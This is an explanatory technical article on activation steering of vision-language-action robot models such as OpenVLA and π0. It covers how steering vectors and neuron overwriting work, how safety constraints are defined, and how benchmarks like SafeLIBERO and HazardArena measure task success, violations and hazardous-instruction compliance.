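# Activation steering of vision-language-action models for safe robot manipulation

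## Vision-language-action models, activation steering and safety constraints

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs movements for a robot. Most VLA research concerns manipulation, in which a robot arm picks up, moves or opens things with its end effector, the gripper or tool at the end of the arm. A VLA is one kind of policy, which is what roboticists call any program that chooses the next action from what it observes. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Pure Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models*, contrast VLAs with older systems, which kept vision, planning and control in separate hand-built parts and worked well in factories but poorly in places that change.

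A VLA begins as a vision-language model, a network trained on pictures and text from the web that can, for instance, answer a question about a photograph. Its developers then train it further on recordings of robots performing tasks, hoping that what it learned about carrots and bowls from the web will help it move them.

The trained model may still move in ways its user does not want, such as swinging a full cup too high or picking up a fork when only a banana is acceptable. One remedy is more training. Another is activation steering, in which an engineer leaves the network's weights (the fixed numbers that training produced) as they are and changes its activations (the numbers the network computes for each input) while the robot is working.

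### One control step

*OpenVLA* (2024), from Stanford, Berkeley and several other institutions, describes an open model of the same name with 7 billion weights. It is the easiest model to trace from camera image to arm movement. For example, its input could be an image of a table and the instruction "put the carrot in the bowl".

Two networks called image encoders divide the image into 256 patches and compute a list of numbers for each patch. A small network called the projector converts these lists into the format that a language model uses for words. The software splits the instruction into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token its own list of numbers. The image patches and instruction tokens form one sequence, and every item in it counts as a token from here on.

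The sequence then enters a language model, in this case Llama 2. Like nearly all current language models, it is a transformer, a stack of layers through which every token passes. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. A layer consists of attention and a feed-forward network. Attention brings information from other tokens into a token's vector, so the vector for "carrot" can include information from the image patches where the carrot lies. The feed-forward network processes each token separately, and its units are what people usually call neurons. One run through the whole stack is called a forward pass.

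After the last layer, a language model normally turns the final vector into probabilities for the next word. OpenVLA replaces the 256 least-used entries in the vocabulary with action tokens, so it can predict movements in the same way. A command has seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing. For each number, the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data is divided into 256 equal bins, each with its own token. If vertical movements ranged from 2 cm down to 2 cm up per step, a bin would be about 0.16 mm wide. The model produces the seven tokens autoregressively, meaning one at a time, with each depending on those before it.

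Software converts the tokens back into numbers, and a low-level controller turns the command into positions, velocities or torques for the joints. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats low-level control as separate from the choice of action. A safety filter, which checks and corrects a policy's commands, sits between the two. The arm moves a little, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats about six times a second on one consumer graphics card. The original OpenVLA keeps no record of earlier pictures, so its input at each step is a single image and the instruction (*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, 2025).

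### Models that output a stretch of movement

Six commands a second is slow for delicate work. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), from the company Physical Intelligence, takes a different approach. Its model combines a vision-language backbone of 3 billion weights with a separate set of 300 million weights, the action expert, which handles only the robot's joint angles and movements. The model takes two or three camera images, the instruction and the joint angles, and produces 50 future actions at once, called an action chunk.

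The action expert generates the chunk by flow matching. It starts from random noise in the shape of a chunk and moves it in small steps towards a sensible movement. Write A(τ) for the partly finished chunk, with τ running from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished actions), and u for the velocity that the network computes from the chunk and the observation o. Each step is then

A(τ + 0.1) = A(τ) + 0.1 · u(A(τ), o)

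and ten steps complete the chunk. In training, the developers mix a recorded action chunk A with noise ε, as τA + (1 − τ)ε, and train the network to output the direction from the noise to the action, A − ε. (Black and colleagues print this target with the opposite sign, which does not fit their own stepping rule.) Take a single number in the chunk, with a noise value of −0.4 and a correct action of 0.6. The velocity is 1.0, each step adds 0.1, and after ten steps the value is 0.6. A real network recomputes the velocity at every step, and it varies.

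The backbone processes the images and the instruction only once per chunk. The policy stores the attention keys and values from that pass and runs only the action expert for each of the ten flow steps. On the same type of card as OpenVLA, Black and colleagues measured 14 milliseconds for the image encoders, 32 for the pass over images and instruction and 27 for the ten flow steps, 73 in all. An arm that takes 20 commands a second carries out 16 of the 50 actions before the policy runs again, and their faster arms, at 50 commands a second, carry out 25. New images therefore can't affect the policy's commands for 0.8 seconds on the slower arms and half a second on the faster ones.

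A later model, π0.5 (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), first generates a text subtask such as "pick up the plate". Its action expert then produces an action chunk based on this subtask instead of the user's original request.

Most current VLAs resemble one of these two designs. According to *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026), backbones mostly have 2 to 4 billion weights, and the part that produces actions usually uses flow matching, the closely related method of diffusion, or discrete tokens. Some models are mixed cases, such as a variant of OpenVLA covered in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), whose developers replaced the token output with a small network that outputs continuous numbers directly.

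### Where activations can change

OpenVLA has a single stack of layers and produces every action token from the last layer's output. An engineer can change the residual stream after any layer, either while the network processes the image and instruction or as it generates each of the seven action tokens. Even a change after the last layer affects the action, because the model computes the token probabilities from the residual stream at that point.

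π0 offers two places, and they behave differently. The backbone and the action expert have separate weights and meet only in attention, where the action tokens draw on the backbone's tokens layer by layer. A change to the backbone's residual stream therefore reaches the arm indirectly, through the stored keys and values of the layers above it. A change after the backbone's last layer comes too late to have any effect on the movement. A change inside the action expert acts on the emerging movement itself, and the engineer can apply it at all ten flow steps or at some of them. The vectors also differ in size, with 2,048 numbers per token in the backbone and 1,024 in the expert, so a steering vector made for one does not fit the other.

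Researchers disagree about whether it is better to steer the backbone or the action expert. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, steer the backbone. They found that simple linear formulas can recover the gripper's position and other quantities from its activations, in both OpenVLA and the π0 family. Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, steer the action expert because they suspect that the backbone already holds most of what the task requires and the expert fails to use it. In π0.5, the effect of steering the backbone could in principle also depend on timing, since steering could change what the robot sets out to do only while the backbone is writing the subtask, and after that could change only how the robot does it.

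None of these changes can act in the middle of a chunk, because steering works only while the network is computing, and π0 computes nothing for half a second or more between runs. If someone's hand enters the workspace just after a chunk has begun, only something outside the policy can stop the arm in time.

### The steering vector

Activation steering came from work on language models in 2023 and 2024. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran the prompts "Love" and "Hate" through a model, subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added the difference while the model continued other texts. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged the differences over hundreds of such pairs to reduce noise.

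Turner and colleagues showed the effect in text by giving their model the opening "I hate you because". Without steering, the model continued with an insult. With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector, and the same weights and prompt, it continued with a declaration of affection.

The averaged version, the difference of means, is still in common use. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a work of 2026, adopts it as the simpler and well-supported construction. For a robot, an engineer would collect moments in which the arm shows some behaviour, say lifting an object high, and moments in which it does not, and record the activations at one layer in both sets. The steering vector v is

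v = mean(activations with the behaviour) − mean(activations without it)

and the edit, at that layer and while the robot runs, is

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation the network computed, h′ is the activation passed to the next layer, and α is the steering strength.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers. Two moments with a high lift gave (2, 1) and (4, 3), so their mean is (3, 2). Two moments with a low lift gave (0, 1) and (2, 1), so their mean is (1, 1). The difference between the means, v, is (2, 1). While the robot is working, the network computes h = (1, 1.5). Adding αv with α = 0.5 gives (2, 2), which lies among the high-lift examples. A negative strength moves the activation in the opposite direction, so α = −0.5 gives (0, 1). With α = 3 the result is (7, 4.5), far outside the recorded examples, which therefore can't show how the later layers will respond. In language models,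 Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers degraded the text, so they restricted the range.

The formula captures whatever differs between the two sets, and the intended behaviour may be only part of that. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) gives the same two equations for language models and warns that sets of prompts often also differ in length, syntax or format, so the vector may encode these instead. Robot recordings can have the same problem. If the arm lifted high only when a tall box stood in its path, the vector will partly encode the box. Two behaviours can also yield nearly the same vector, a problem that *VIAS* (2026) raises for language models. If the vectors for "slow" and "low" were almost parallel in a VLA, no choice of strengths would make the arm slow and high.

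Steering also requires choosing a layer, the tokens to steer, and a trigger, which is the rule for when to switch steering on. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the largest effect near layer 13 in the smaller of their two models. There is no reason to expect the same layer to work best in a VLA, so each new model needs its own search. Other methods overwrite single neurons or multiply the activations by a matrix instead of adding a vector.

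### Three kinds of safety constraint

Safety can mean several things on a robot, and the difficulty for steering depends on which of them is at stake.

**Limits on motion** concern speed, height or force. For example, Buurmeijer and colleagues require the arm to lift an object by no more than 10 cm while carrying it in one test, and by at least 20 cm in another. Evaluators can use the gripper's recorded path to check whether a rollout (one complete attempt at the task) meets such a limit, without judging what the objects are.

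ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices* (ISO, 2016), is a specification for robots that work beside people. Its introduction gives speed and force as examples of what the control system must govern when people and robots share a workspace. According to *ISO/TS 15066 Explained*, an article on a trade association's site, the specification lists a maximum force and pressure for each part of the body. The list draws on a University of Mainz study of when pain begins, with 100 subjects and 29 areas of the body. A VLA in a home kitchen would fall outside the formal scope, which covers only industrial robots, though ISO (2016) notes that the principles can help elsewhere. Force is also hard for the models described above to handle. OpenVLA takes in an image and π0 takes in images and joint angles, and neither has a force sensor among its inputs.

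**Forbidden regions and objects** are things the robot must not touch. In one test by Buurmeijer and colleagues, the robot must pick up an item for a blender from a table with a banana and a metal fork on it. In another, it must pick a bowl for the oven, and one of the two bowls is plastic. The unsteered π0.5 took the fork in 48% of 50 rollouts and the plastic bowl in 52%, close to chance. The forbidden region can also be part of an object. When the same researchers asked for a mug full of coffee, the robot gripped it by the rim, with one finger in the liquid, in 86% of rollouts. It picked up the mug every time, so the task completion rate alone would not have revealed the problem. Unlike a height limit, these constraints depend on recognising things in the image.

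**Instructions that the robot must not carry out** pose a different problem, because the task itself is the hazard. A robot told to "put the aerosol can on the hot stove" could start a fire even if every movement is slow, low and clear of obstacles. A chatbot can refuse such a request in words, but OpenVLA outputs seven action tokens whatever the instruction, and π0 outputs 50 actions, so neither has a ready way to decline. Someone has to decide what the arm should do instead, such as staying still, retreating or putting the can down somewhere harmless.

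### Why steer a finished model

Training a VLA takes a lot of computation and data. OpenVLA required 64 data-centre GPUs for 14 days, or about 21,500 GPU-hours, and 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations. Adapting the finished model to a new task takes far less. It required 10 to 150 demonstrations and 5 to 15 hours on eight GPUs, or 10 to 15 hours on one GPU with a method that trains only 1.4% of the weights. Many laboratories can manage that, but each new preference requires someone to collect demonstrations of it and then train the model again. This is too slow for a user who wants a cup carried lower today and higher tomorrow.

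Steering needs examples as well. Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted their formulas on 50 rollouts of the unmodified policy, and Miao and colleagues use 15 rollouts per task. These are labelled recordings of what the robot already does, so nobody has to demonstrate the desired behaviour by hand. Steering also takes less computing than fine-tuning, though not always much less. In Panickssery and colleagues' comparison on a language model, a steering vector took less than five minutes on one processor and fine-tuning took ten minutes on two.

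Changing the instruction would take even less effort and is the obvious first step. In the blender test, the robot chose the banana, the safe option, in 40% of rollouts with a prompt written to encourage that choice and in 52% without it. With 50 rollouts each, that gap could well be chance, but there is no sign that the prompt helped.

Any correction also has to fit inside the control step. When OpenVLA's developers compressed the model's weights to 8-bit numbers to save memory, it slowed to 1.2 commands a second on their test machine, while the robot's controller expected five. Success on the test tasks fell from 71% to 58%. A 4-bit version, which ran at 3 commands a second, scored 72%. The 8-bit and uncompressed models predicted actions about equally well on recorded data, so the developers attributed the drop to the slower speed. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) notes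 that each extra pass through the action expert also adds delay. Adding a vector to an activation takes almost no time; Buurmeijer and colleagues measured about 1% extra on π0.5.

### Why a mistake costs more than in text

Panickssery and colleagues tested steered language models on 50 separate questions for each behaviour, so a bad answer to one question did not affect the next. In robot manipulation, however, each action moves the arm and sometimes the objects, and the policy must choose its next action from an image of the result. A slightly wrong movement produces a slightly unfamiliar image, which is likely to make the next action a little worse. Buurmeijer and colleagues give these compounding errors as one reason why methods for language models do not transfer directly to vision-language-action models.

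Steering can make this worse because a fixed vector pushes the same way at every step, while random errors in a policy's commands partly cancel out. Suppose the vector adds 1 mm of unintended downward motion to each movement, and the arm carries out 16 relative movements before the policy runs again. The gripper is then 16 mm too low when the next image arrives, enough to hit the edge of a bowl. If the policy responds by moving up, the steering still pushes down. The vector is computed from recordings of unsteered rollouts, so there is less reason to trust it the further the steered arm strays from them.

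Timing also matters because, as Buurmeijer and colleagues point out, the activations early in a rollout may not yet show how the robot will grasp an object, and later steering cannot undo the grasp once the robot has made it. A language model can correct a bad sentence in the next one, but a robot that has grasped a mug with its finger in the coffee has to let go and start again, which may not be possible if the mug has tipped over.

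## Measuring task success and risk when a robot policy is steered

A steered robot may still break the safety rule that the steering should enforce, or it may become too hesitant or clumsy to do its job. An experiment has to measure both safety and task success, and one often improves while the other worsens.

### Four rates

Researchers mostly summarise a set of rollouts with some of these rates:

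- The **task success rate** is the share of rollouts in which the robot completes the instructed task.
- The **violation rate** is the share in which it breaks a stated safety constraint. When the constraint concerns obstacles, papers usually call this the collision rate, or report the share of rollouts without a collision.
- The **safe success rate** is the share in which the robot completes the task and breaks no constraint.
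- The **attack success rate** is the share of hazardous instructions that the robot carries out.

An arm that never moves has a violation rate and an attack success rate of zero. Something close to this happens in practice. *DetAug* (O'Mahoney, Zoellner and Havoutis, 2026) tested CAPE, which bends a planned movement away from obstacles, on long tasks in cluttered scenes. The arm avoided collisions in 79.0% of rollouts but completed the task in only 3.0%. The paper reports that arms corrected this way often stall or run out of time instead of finding a path round the obstacle.

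The task success rate can be just as misleading. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran an unmodified π0.5 in scenes with a moving obstacle. In one group of tasks, it succeeded in 86.5% of rollouts but hit something in 84.5%, and its safe success rate was 14.5%.

The safe success rate reflects both problems, but it weights all failures equally. A robot that stops halfway through a task lowers the rate as much as one that knocks over a pan of hot oil.

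Here is an invented example, in which a robot attempts a task 100 times without steering and 100 times with it.

| Outcome (invented numbers) | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task, hit nothing | 50 | 55 |
| Completed the task, hit something | 30 | 5 |
| Failed, hit something | 10 | 10 |
| Failed, hit nothing | 10 | 30 |

Steering lowers task success from 80% to 60% and violations from 40% to 15%, so the two metrics, taken separately, would lead to opposite decisions about whether to use it. Safe success rises from 50% to 55%, which suggests a small benefit, though a gap of that size could easily be chance. The attack success rate does not apply because the robot received no hazardous instructions.

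Whether to steer depends on how bad a collision is. Suppose each completed task adds 1 point and each collision subtracts c points. The unsteered robot scores 80 − 40c and the steered one 60 − 15c, so steering is better when c is above 0.8. The value of c may be well below that for a robot that nudges a plastic cup, but it is far above it for a robot that works next to a person.

Collisions in failed rollouts raise the violation rate but do not affect task success or safe success. If all 40 steered failures had ended in a collision and none of the 20 unsteered failures had, the violation rate would have risen from 30% to 45% with steering. Readers therefore cannot calculate the violation rate from a paper that reports collisions only among successful rollouts.

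Reporting task success and violations separately doesn't show the safe success rate, which is the share of rollouts that complete the task without a violation. That rate is at least the task success rate minus the violation rate, and at most the smaller of the task success rate and the violation-free rate. For example, a safety filter called AEGIS had 67.5% task success and 68.9% collision-free rollouts in its developers' tests, so its safe success rate could have been anywhere from 36.4% to 67.5%.

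### LIBERO and its time limits

Many steering experiments use LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Its four main suites have ten tasks each. The Spatial suite varies the scene layout, Object varies the object to pick up, Goal varies the instruction, and Long combines several steps, such as putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) lists the standard protocol, in which the robot attempts each task from 50 starting states, for 500 rollouts per suite. A rollout ends after 220 control steps in Spatial, 280 in Object, 300 in Goal and 520 in Long.

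These step limits can distort a test of steering. At 20 commands a second, 220 steps last 11 seconds. An arm slowed to half speed by steering may need longer, and the simulator will then record a failure even if the arm was about to finish. Anyone testing "slow" steering should extend the limit or report timeouts separately.

LIBERO also has few hazards. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) observe in *VLSA* that its objects rarely get in the arm's way. Steering can lower the task success rate on LIBERO, but the benchmark has no built-in measure of whether steering made the robot safer.

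### SafeLIBERO

Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO by taking 16 LIBERO tasks, four from each suite, and adding everyday objects as obstacles. At Level I the obstacle stands near the target object, and at Level II it blocks the robot's path. The two levels give 32 scenarios, each run 50 times, for a total of 1,600 rollouts. A collision does not end a rollout, so the robot can hit an obstacle and still complete the task. Unmodified π0.5 completed the task in 57.8% of rollouts and avoided collisions in only 17.1%.

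In both levels, the obstacle stays still unless the robot hits it. Park and colleagues added a Level III, in which the obstacle moves in a straight line for 1.5 seconds and then stops. They made it slower than the arm so that a good safety system should be able to avoid it. A system that locates obstacles only at the start will rely on an outdated position.

SafeLIBERO scores from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same policy, because two later groups found problems with the benchmark and changed it. O'Mahoney and colleagues dropped about 20% of it because every way of grasping or releasing the object in the training demonstrations would collide with the obstacle. Every method they tried scored close to zero on those tasks. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) changed the rules for detecting collisions, adjusted the success criteria and ran the controllers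 at 100 commands a second. With these changes, π0.5 completed 49.1% of rollouts instead of 57.8%, and avoided collisions in 23.1% instead of 17.1%. Chance alone would rarely produce gaps that large with 1,600 rollouts under each version.

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a newer benchmark with stricter scoring. Its 75 tasks include moving obstacles, human hands holding objects and hazardous instructions. In the physical tasks, any violation ends the rollout and counts as a failure, so the success rate includes only safe successes. The benchmark also reports collisions, which helps separate the kinds of failure. When π0.5 had to move around unfamiliar objects in a simulated hand, it succeeded in 51.3% of rollouts, collided in 10.0% and failed without a collision in the remaining 38.7%. Across the benchmark, some collision-free failures came from arms that halted or swung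 back and forth until time ran out, and others from arms that picked up the wrong object.

### HazardArena

Tests with obstacles don't cover tasks that are themselves hazardous. If a robot fails to push a fork into a power strip when told to, the policy's training may discourage the action, or the robot may just be bad at inserting things. Chen, Gao and colleagues designed their benchmark, *HazardArena* (2026), to distinguish these explanations.

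The benchmark has 51 hazardous tasks in seven categories: food, property, chemicals, privacy, fire, personal injury and electricity. Each has safe counterparts that require the same kind of movement in the same setting. For example, the robot places a power bank on a tray in a safe scene and on a stove top in the unsafe one. The software records three events in each rollout:

- **Attempt**: the gripper comes within 10 cm of the relevant object.
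- **Commit**: the gripper or the object it carries reaches a position from which the harm is about to happen, such as the space just above a bin into which the robot is about to drop someone's ring.
- **Success**: the robot completes the task, which in an unsafe scene means that it completes the hazard.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned four VLAs on safe demonstrations only, 1,000 in total, and tested them on ten pairs of safe and hazardous tasks. In all four models, further training raised success on both kinds of task. By the end, π0 completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the hazardous ones, so it carried out the hazardous tasks about nine tenths as often as the safe ones. Its attack success rate of 33% therefore doesn't show that it declines two thirds of hazardous instructions, since it also failed 64% of the safe tasks. It reached the commit stage in 61% of the unsafe rollouts.

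Ranking models by commit rate instead of attack success rate can reverse their order. When the task was to insert a metal object into an outlet, NORA completed the insertion in 34% of rollouts and VLA-Adapter in 36%, but NORA reached the commit stage in 62% and VLA-Adapter in 46%. NORA's attack success rate was slightly lower because it more often failed to complete the insertion after committing.

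The pattern held on a physical arm, with 100 trials per condition. π0 completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the hazardous ones. Chen and colleagues then added training examples in which the arm approaches the scene and returns to its starting position without carrying out the hazardous task. The hazardous completion rate fell to 0.4%, while the safe completion rate stayed about the same, at 47.4%. This training also worked well on average in simulation, where most of the remaining failures involved safe and unsafe instructions that were hard to tell apart, such as those about handing an object to a baby.

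An average over hazard categories can hide a complete failure in one of them. In one test, an outside vision-language model that judged whether an action was safe caught 77% of hazards on average, but none in the property category, which includes throwing away valuables.

The same tests suit steering well. A method that suppresses hazardous behaviour should lower the commit rate in the unsafe scenes and leave success in the safe scenes unchanged. A method that makes the arm worse at everything would lower both, and an attack success rate alone can't distinguish the two methods.

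### How many rollouts are enough

Suppose a steered robot violates no constraints in 50 rollouts. If its true violation rate is p and the rollouts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^50. The chance is 4.5% for p = 6% and 61% for p = 1%, so a robot that violates a constraint in one of every hundred rollouts will usually pass the test.

If a policy completes n rollouts with no violations, the conventional 95% upper confidence bound on its violation rate is the p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. At any higher rate, n rollouts without a violation would occur less than 5% of the time. When n is large, the bound is about 3/n.

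| Rollouts without a violation | Highest violation rate not ruled out (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,600 | 0.19% |

Ruling out a violation rate of 1% takes about 300 rollouts without a violation, and 1% may still be too high. At that rate, a kitchen robot that did 50 tasks a day would break the constraint once every two days on average.

Steering experiments are usually smaller than this. Buurmeijer and colleagues used 50 rollouts in the fork, bowl and mug tests. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) ran 100 rollouts per setting, 10 on each of ten simulated tasks. These samples are large enough to show that steering changes the movement, which was the aim of the experiments, but too small to show that violations are rare. In HazardArena's physical test, the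 arm handed the hazardous object to the baby (a soft mannequin) in 0 of 100 trials after the extra training, but even that result is compatible with a true rate of 3%.

Comparing two methods takes many rollouts as well. For a rate p measured over n rollouts, the 95% margin of error is roughly

± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points with 50 rollouts, 5 with 400 and 2.5 with 1,600. In the invented example, safe success rises from 50 to 55 out of 100, but the margin of error on that 5-point difference is about 14 points. If the true rates were 50% and 55%, an experimenter would need nearly 1,600 rollouts for each method, about the size of all of SafeLIBERO, to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

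Experimenters can reduce this number by starting the steered and unsteered robots from identical states and looking at the cases where the outcome changed. Häon and colleagues fixed the random seeds of their simulations, which makes this comparison possible.

The real uncertainty is larger than the formulas suggest for two reasons. First, rollouts of the same task are alike, so 50 rollouts without a violation when handling a mug are weak evidence of safety with a knife. Second, researchers often try many settings and report the best. If ten steering strengths all have a true violation rate of 6% and each is tested in 50 rollouts, there is a 37% chance that at least one shows no violations. Häon and colleagues tried six strengths with each of two sizes of neuron group, so a search of this size is not unusual. Choosing the strength on one set of rollouts and measuring its violation rate on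 another avoids this second problem.

### Height and speed as stand-ins for safety

Because LIBERO has few hazards, steering researchers often measure a property of the movement instead. In simulation, Häon and colleagues measured how far the end effector moved. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered the height and speed of the arm. These quantities are easy to record and plausibly related to safety, since a higher arm clears more obstacles and a slower one hits less hard. But they are proxies and don't always track safety. In one example from Babu and colleagues, the robot had to put a mug in a microwave. Steering with a fixed strength raised the arm as intended, but the arm hit the top of the microwave.

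Whether steering appears to help can also depend on the statistic used. In another invented example, a robot should carry a cup low, and software records its height 20 times a second for five seconds. Without steering, 40 of the 100 readings are at 5 cm and 60 are at 20 cm. With steering, 97 are at 10 cm, but the arm jerks up to 35 cm for the other three. Steering therefore lowers the mean height from 14 cm to 10.75 cm but raises the maximum from 20 cm to 35 cm.

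| Statistic (invented numbers) | Unsteered | Steered | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean height | 14 cm | 10.8 cm | Steered |
| 95th percentile | 20 cm | 10 cm | Steered |
| Maximum | 20 cm | 35 cm | Unsteered |
| Area above 15 cm | 15 cm·s | 3 cm·s | Steered |
| Area above 25 cm | 0 | 1.5 cm·s | Unsteered |

The area above a threshold is the arm's height in excess of that threshold, added up over time. The steered arm would hit a shelf at 25 cm and the unsteered arm would not, but the mean doesn't show this. If the concern is that a cup spends too long high above a hard floor, the area above 15 cm may be the better measure, and by that measure steering helps.

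The 95th percentile can miss a collision because it ignores the highest 5% of the readings. In a five-second rollout, those readings cover a quarter of a second, and a collision can happen in less time than that. Evaluators like the 95th percentile because one faulty sensor reading cannot change it much, whereas a single reading can set the maximum.

Mean height is a poor guide for a different reason. A robot has to lower its arm to grasp an object and to put it down, however it carries the object in between, and these low phases dilute the effect of steering on the mean. Mean height can also be high because the robot failed, as when steering for height stops the arm from ever descending to the object.

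Mean speed has the same problem. An arm that moves at 0.5 metres per second half the time and stands still the other half has a mean speed of 0.25 metres per second. An arm that moves steadily at 0.3 metres per second has a higher mean, but the stop-and-go arm carries almost three times as much kinetic energy into a collision while it is moving, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed.

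Averages also depend on which rollouts they include. For unmodified π0.5 on SafeLIBERO, Hu and colleagues report an average of 260.8 steps per rollout, including rollouts that ran out of time. Wilkinson and colleagues report 160.6, counting only successful rollouts. This difference in counting probably explains much of the gap, although their other rules differed too.

Writing the constraint down before the experiment removes most of these choices. For example, "Never lift the cup more than 10 cm" requires measuring the maximum lift height in each rollout, and the violation rate is the fraction of rollouts in which it exceeds 10 cm.

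### What simulation leaves out

Most of the figures above come from simulators, which can record collisions between objects that do not visibly touch. MuJoCo, the physics engine behind SafeLIBERO, computes contact with simplified shapes that can extend beyond an object's visible surface. Wilkinson and colleagues checked which of the recorded collisions involved real overlap between the visible objects. They found that 89% did for the unmodified policy, but only 41% did for their safety filter. Counting every recorded collision would have made the filter look less effective than it was.

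Simulators also supply information that a robot would have to work out for itself. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, a 2026 study of another collision-avoidance method, reads obstacle positions directly from the simulator so that control can be judged separately from perception. Wilkinson and colleagues likewise gave the correct obstacle label to the filters they compared. Both choices are reasonable for comparing methods, but they make the absolute collision rates too optimistic for a robot with only cameras.

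Cui and colleagues say that their simulated benchmark cannot fully capture real contact, hardware delays or unpredictable human behaviour. Delays matter especially for VLAs, given how much OpenVLA's success fell when it ran too slowly for its controller. Collision rates don't measure severity either. They count a carton that shifts by a millimetre and a glass that shatters equally, and they don't show how much force a person would have felt.

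Physical trials solve some of these problems. In the HazardArena trials, a supervisor stood by with an emergency stop, the cigarette was unlit, and the power strip was disconnected from the mains. Such tests can show whether the arm would have carried out the hazardous action, but not how much harm would have followed.

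## Overwriting neurons linked to words such as "up" and "slow"

Häon and colleagues at Berkeley say they were the first to steer VLAs through the models' activations. A VLA starts out as a vision-language model, so some of its neurons may still correspond to words such as "slow". The group asked whether switching those neurons on would slow the arm down.

Their method needs no robot recordings because it chooses the neurons by inspecting the model's weights. They considered using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features, but decided that robot datasets were too small to train one well.

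### From a neuron to a list of words

What a layer's feed-forward network adds to a token's running vector x is a sum with one term per neuron:

FFN(x) = m₁(x)·w₁ + m₂(x)·w₂ + m₃(x)·w₃ + …

Here mᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i, a single number that depends on the input. The neuron's value vector, wᵢ, is part of the weights and stays the same for every input. Each neuron therefore moves the residual stream along a fixed line, by an amount that depends on the input. A negative activation moves it in the opposite direction. OpenVLA has about 352,000 of these neurons across its 32 layers.

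A value vector has the same dimension as the residual stream, so an engineer can multiply it by the matrix that the model uses at the end to score every token in its vocabulary. The result shows which words the neuron would make more likely if its contribution went straight to the output. Mor Geva and colleagues developed this technique for language models in 2022.

Suppose the residual stream had two numbers and the vocabulary three words. The neuron's value vector is (2, 1), and the output matrix has the rows (1.5, 1) for "up", (0, 1) for "cup" and (−1, 0) for "slow". The dot product of the value vector with each row gives scores of 4, 1 and −2. Softmax converts these scores to probabilities of about 95% for "up", 5% for "cup" and almost nothing for "slow", so this would count as an "up" neuron.

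Some real neurons are almost as easy to interpret. In π0, one neuron in layer 15 is linked to "tough", "strength" and "strongest", and one in the last layer is linked to given names such as Javier and Felipe. Others are linked to word fragments with no obvious connection to each other.

Training on robot data could have erased these meanings, since a VLA only has to output actions. To check, Häon and colleagues drew ten random neurons from each layer of π0 and ten from each layer of PaliGemma, the vision-language model π0 was built from. A neuron counted as meaningful if at least four of its top 30 tokens shared a pattern. The two models had similar proportions of meaningful neurons. Action tokens had spread through every layer of π0 but were most common in the last.

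This technique treats a vector from the middle of the network as though it were in the format the output step expects. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods for language models, cautions that this may be less accurate for parts inside a feed-forward network than for the residual stream itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that projecting activations onto the vocabulary shows a correlation but does not test what the favoured words do in the model's computation.

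According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models*, tools built for language models can produce plausible numbers on a VLA even when those numbers no longer mean what they do for a language model. OpenVLA never outputs the word "up", so a neuron that favours that word can move the arm only through its effect on later layers, or through action tokens that it also happens to favour.

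### Choosing the neurons and fixing their activations

Häon and colleagues chose neurons in two ways. One was to read the lists of favoured words and pick neurons by hand, which they did for "fast" and "slow" in simulation and for all the tests on a physical arm.

For "up", they automated the search. They summarised each neuron as the probability-weighted average of the embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words) of its top five tokens. They then grouped neurons with similar summaries, using 10, 20 or 40 nearest neighbours, and chose the group whose average was closest to the embedding of "up".

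The ten neurons listed for "up" are mostly convincing, since most of their top tokens are "up", "Up" or "UP". But one neuron's top tokens include "left", and another's include "Down". A third neuron's second-ranked token is an action token for the value 0.428. OpenVLA uses the same action tokens for all seven numbers in a command, so this token could mean an upward movement, a sideways movement or a rotation, depending on which number the model is producing.

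The steering itself replaces the activation of each chosen neuron with a constant α, the steering strength, and leaves all the others alone. If S is the set of chosen neurons, the change to the feed-forward output is

Δ = sum over i in S of (α − mᵢ(x))·wᵢ

The "up" neuron above, with value vector (2, 1), might have an activation of 0.5 for some image and so contribute (1, 0.5). Fixing the activation at 10 makes the contribution (20, 10). If the activation would otherwise have been 12, fixing it at 10 reduces the contribution.

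Overwriting a neuron's activation with a fixed value differs from adding a steering vector, which adds the same amount to whatever the network computed. A neuron with a fixed activation stops responding to the camera image. If it was normally active only while the arm was lifting something, it is now equally active while the arm reaches down to grasp.

### OpenVLA in simulation

The first test used an OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO-Long. Häon and colleagues fixed 10 or 20 "fast" neurons, or 10 or 20 "slow" ones, at strengths between 2 and 20 and compared how far the end effector moved.

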